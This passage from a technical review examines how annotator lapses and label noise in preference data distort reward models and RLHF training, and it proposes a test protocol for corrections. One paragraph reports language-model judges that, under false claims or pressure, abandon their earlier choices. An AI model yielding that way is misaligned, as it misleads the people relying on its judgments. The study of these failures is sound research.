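| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Five of the methods had both a removing and a flipping version, and removing scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons between them. This fits the earlier argument that a lapse contains no judgment to recover, although these methods also catch honest disagreement.

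The individual scores are less reliable than the overall pattern. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the labels that all six models rejected lowered the score to 3.27, while removing the larger set that a majority rejected raised it to 8.48. Label quality is unlikely to explain this difference, so results may vary a lot between training runs. The reward model that scored the results may also share biases with the six that voted on the labels.

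*RLTHF* (2025) reports a benefit from flipping labels. It flipped those that its reward model contradicted, which made up 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Models trained with DPO after flipping beat the starting model more often than those trained on the original labels. The paper compared flipping only with leaving the labels unchanged, so removing the contradicted labels might have worked better.

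### How an error in the reward changes behavior

The effect of a wrong reward depends on how the developer uses it. The simplest use is best-of-n, which means generating several outputs and picking the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so the choice stays the same if lapses shrink every gap between scores by the same factor.

Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and then the scale matters. With a penalty of strength k, the ideal trained model produces each output with a probability proportional to

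starting probability × exp(reward / k)

as *When Human Preferences Flip* sets out. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their true reward gap is 4. At k = 1, the trained model should prefer the better one by exp(4), or 55 to 1. If lapses at λ = 0.1 reduce the fitted gap to 2.65, the odds are only 14 to 1.

The difference is largest for rare, serious failures. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and the harmless alternative has a true reward 4 higher. At k = 1, training on the true reward would reduce the harmful answer to 0.2%, and training on the compressed reward would reduce it to 0.8%. If the true gap is 8, the rates are 0.004% and 0.6%, so the harmful answer is about 150 times as common after training on the compressed reward as after training on the true one.

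Lowering the penalty can correct the odds when lapses compress all reward gaps by the same factor, but not when they compress some gaps more than others. A penalty of 0.66 restores the odds for the gap of 4 to 55 to 1. But for a true gap of 1, which lapses compress to 0.89, the same penalty gives odds of 3.8 to 1 instead of the correct 2.7 to 1. With a very weak penalty, the scale hardly matters because the model almost always gives the better answer.

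A false reward for length increases the share of long answers in both uses. In the earlier example, annotators chose the longer answer regardless of quality in a fifth of judgments, which gave long answers a bonus of 0.41. If half of the starting model's answers are long and length is unrelated to quality, training at k = 1 raises the share of long answers to 60%. At k = 0.1, it reaches 98%. Best-of-n also amplifies the bonus's effect. If true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen answer is long about 67% of the time with 16 candidates and 72% with 64.

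### What noisy labels did to language models

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) made the first systematic measurements, in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller model wrote pairs of summaries or chat replies, the reward model labeled them, and the researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels. They then trained the smaller model on these labels with DPO and counted how often the reward model scored the trained model's outputs above those of the starting model.

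Below 30% noise, ten more percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, they could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%, where the labels contain no information. One would expect this pattern because flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies their value by (1 - 2ε)². Labels are worth 64% as much as clean ones at ε = 10%, 16% at 30% and 1% at 45%.

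The abstract uses the 30-point loss as its example, and *When Human Preferences Flip* repeats it but omits the condition that noise was already above 40%. If annotators guess at random when they lapse, 40% noise would mean they lapsed on 80% of comparisons. A lapse rate of 10% flips only 5% of labels, which is in the flat part of the curve.

Gao and colleagues also tested three ways to repair the damage. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model did not help, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made things worse. Keeping only pairs with a large reward gap helped when the errors came from close calls, but not when they were random flips, because those are equally common at every gap. Coin-toss lapses are also equally common at every gap, so a developer can't remove them by discarding close calls. The filter also used the true reward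 gaps, which a real developer doesn't have.

In these experiments, the type of noise made no significant difference at a given noise rate, but later work qualifies this. *When Human Preferences Flip* used a rule based on length and other features to choose which labels to reverse, then trained Pythia-1B with DPO on the result. On HH_Golden, a dataset where preferred and rejected answers differ clearly in style, reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy on clean test labels from 98.9% to 93.5% and the win rate against the starting model from 87% to 34%.

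On UltraFeedback, the same method gave almost the opposite result. With 40% of labels reversed, accuracy was 52%, close to guessing, but the model still won 64% of the time, compared with 67% in a run with no reversed labels and a larger training set. Neither accuracy nor the share of wrong labels reliably predicted the trained model's behavior.

On a newer model, Luo and colleagues confirmed that random flips hurt plain DPO, while their reliability weights avoided that decline.

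### Simulated mistakes in control tasks

Researchers who train simulated robots from comparisons know the true reward, so they can measure the damage more directly. For this purpose, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built artificial teachers in *B-Pref* that compare two short clips of a robot. The "oracle" teacher always picks the clip with more reward, and the "mistake" teacher does the same but flips its answer 10% of the time, which corresponds to λ = 20%. Other teachers give more weight to the end of a clip, skip poor pairs, or call similar clips equal.

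The two learning methods that Lee and colleagues tested often did poorly with the mistake teacher, and smoothing the labels helped only marginally. They describe the smoothing as following Christiano and colleagues, but it uses the calculation behind conservative DPO, not the lapse likelihood, so this test provides little evidence about the lapse likelihood.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines discarding with flipping. It trains on labels that are plausible under the reward model, flips those with a probability below one in a thousand, and discards the rest. Before using any labels, it trains the reward model on a signal that rewards exploration. The paper compares *RIME* with PEBBLE, the stronger of the two methods in *B-Pref*, on six tasks with 10% to 30% of labels flipped to introduce errors. Averaged over the noise rates, *RIME* did clearly better on five tasks and about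 the same on the sixth.

The table shows how much each remedy helped a walking robot trained with 30% of labels flipped. All runs used 1,000 comparisons except the last, which used 500.

| Method | Return |
| --- | --- |
| PEBBLE | 431 |
| PEBBLE with smoothed labels | 425 |
| PEBBLE, discarding the labels with the largest losses | 572 |
| *RIME* without flipping | 693 |
| *RIME* | 741 |
| *RIME* with half as many comparisons | 493 |

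Halving the number of comparisons hurt performance almost as much as going back to PEBBLE, so the correction did not remove the need for more labels. Flipping labels helped a little here, but it was unusually safe because the simulated teacher picks the worse clip only by mistake, whereas attentive people also disagree when two clips are close in quality.

Five students without robotics training compared clips of a robot learning backflips, and nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with an expert's reward formula. A robot trained with *RIME* on 100 of these comparisons learned to do consecutive backflips and did much better than one trained with PEBBLE. The students may have had a different idea of a good backflip, so the 40% is not a lapse rate.

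Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested *RIME* with errors that depended on the clips. When they flipped the 30% of labels on which the reward model was least certain, a running robot's return was 182, compared with 473 for random flips. For a walking robot, random flips did more harm. *RIME* came first among four methods in 6% of settings for the running robot, 37% for the walking robot and 44% for a four-legged robot. A method picked at random would come first 25% of the time, so *RIME* did worse than chance only for the running robot.

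Reversing every close call is worse than anything careless people would do, and another of their experiments suggests that natural errors on close calls are fairly harmless. A small vision-language model labeled pairs of images in a task where a cart balances a pole, and got 46% of the labels wrong, mostly on nearly identical images. The learner trained on these labels still reached a return of -201, where zero is best, compared with -2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random.

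### People who did not notice that their choice had changed

Asking annotators to review their choices would be a convenient remedy if they could catch their own errors. Wu tested something similar with 50 people recruited on Prolific. Each person made 20 choices between two AI responses and had to justify ten of them. For four of those ten, the next page showed the response the person had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it.

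Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%, and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. One had preferred an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, but after the swap praised an answer that called Lucifer a planet as "specific and accurate". Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness". In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of swaps.

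People can miss a swap even if they read the response they chose. In 69 of the 200 cases, their reasons matched the response they had originally chosen, so they had evidently read it. In 42 cases, the reasons matched the substituted response, and in 71 they were too vague to tell. The swap was also harder to notice because the page showed only one response instead of both. The experiment therefore doesn't measure λ, but it does suggest that a page asking annotators to confirm or explain their choice would miss most accidental clicks.

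AI judges can also be misled about which response they chose. When Wu calmly but falsely told 15 language models that they had chosen the other response, nine almost always objected, though some relied on the reasons they had just written to catch the error. Without those reasons in the conversation, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. Under explicit pressure to reconsider, the median model gave up its choice 91% of the time.

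Damage to a reward model can also go unnoticed. In the same paper's experiment, flipping 10% of the labels barely changed DeBERTa's accuracy. A statistical test comparing one model trained on the original labels with one trained on corrupted labels detected 10% corruption 64% of the time and 20% corruption every time. Developers can rarely run this test because they have no model trained on clean labels.

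Wu then used the reward models for best-of-n sampling. Another language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored the selected answers. Selecting with a reward model trained on the original labels raised this score by 0.335, while selecting with one trained with half the labels flipped barely raised it. Every reward model gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a rising reward during training is not evidence that the reward is sound.

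### Why ordinary test accuracy misleads

Most developers check a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same annotators, so the test labels contain lapses too. If a model is right on a share a of the pairs and a share ε of the test labels are flipped at random, its measured accuracy is

ε + (1 - 2ε)a

When a tenth of the labels are flipped, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 82%, and a perfect model would score 90%.

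Label noise also shrinks the measured differences between models. Models with true accuracies of 90% and 85% score 82% and 78% on the noisy labels. If the developer scores them on separate test sets, detecting the difference at two standard errors takes about 350 clean labels per model, or 800 noisy ones.

Random flips in the test judgments leave the better model ahead on average, but a habit shared by annotators can put the worse model ahead. If a fifth of the test judgments go to the longer answer regardless of quality, the longer answer wins 60% of evenly matched pairs. A reward model that has learned to prefer longer answers then scores 60% on those pairs, while one without the bias scores 50%.

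Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between rewards. A reward model whose gaps are all a third too small has the same accuracy as one with the right scale, but training on the two can produce different models.

### A test protocol

The first step is to build a test set with very few lapse errors. The developer takes several hundred held-out comparisons, including many with large predicted gaps, and has at least three careful people judge each one independently. If each of them flips 5% of labels on clear pairs, the majority is wrong on only 0.7%. The judges should not see the original label, since Wu's participants mostly accepted whatever choice the page showed as theirs. On close calls, the developer should keep the full split of votes, not just the majority. Extra labels are worth buying for the test set even if they aren't worth buying for training.

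This test set makes it possible to check calibration at large gaps. Suppose plain Bradley-Terry has fitted a gap of 2.65 to 200 pairs whose true gap is 4. It predicts that about 13 of 200 single votes will go to the worse output. Ordinary annotators with λ = 0.1 will produce about 13 such votes, so the reward model looks perfectly calibrated on their labels. Attentive readers will produce only about four. (The comparison needs one reader's vote per pair, because a majority verdict would be more one-sided.)

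The developer next injects lapses by replacing a random 10% of the training labels with coin tosses, then fits the reward again with and without the correction. If λ was 0.10 before, it is now 0.19, so its estimate should rise by 0.09. For a true gap of 4, the gap estimated by plain Bradley-Terry should drop from 2.65 to 2.10, while the estimate from a working correction should stay near 4. Reversing 10% of the labels would be a harsher test, equivalent to replacing 20% with coin tosses.

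A correction that passes may still fail on lapses that follow a cue, so in a further run the developer replaces 10% of the labels with votes for the longer output. On evenly matched pairs, this adds a length bonus of about 0.20 under plain Bradley-Terry. The lapse likelihood should do slightly worse, because it expands small reward gaps by 1/(1 - λ), including false ones. The developer can measure the bonus on pairs on which the careful readers' votes split evenly, but should not build knowledge of the cue into the correction.

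Artificial lapses reflect the developer's assumptions about how annotators lapse. For a more realistic run, the developer can take pairs that careful people have judged and add real labels for them from annotators who failed the golden questions.

Finally, the developer trains language models on the corrected and uncorrected rewards and compares their outputs. Correction usually widens the gaps between the rewards of different responses, so with the same penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model trained on the corrected reward moves further. Any gain might come from that extra movement alone, so the developer should adjust the penalties until both models are equally far from the starting model. If the correction discards labels, the developer can train a third model after discarding the same number at random, to see how much the choice of labels mattered.

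Careful people should judge the outputs without knowing which model wrote them, because either reward model would give higher scores to the language model trained on it. Detecting a win rate of 53% at two standard errors takes about 1,100 prompts. The developer also needs several training runs per reward model to tell a real gain from chance variation between runs. The developer should also compare the average length of the outputs and count serious failures on prompts chosen to provoke them, since a failure that occurs in 0.6% of answers would barely affect the win rate.
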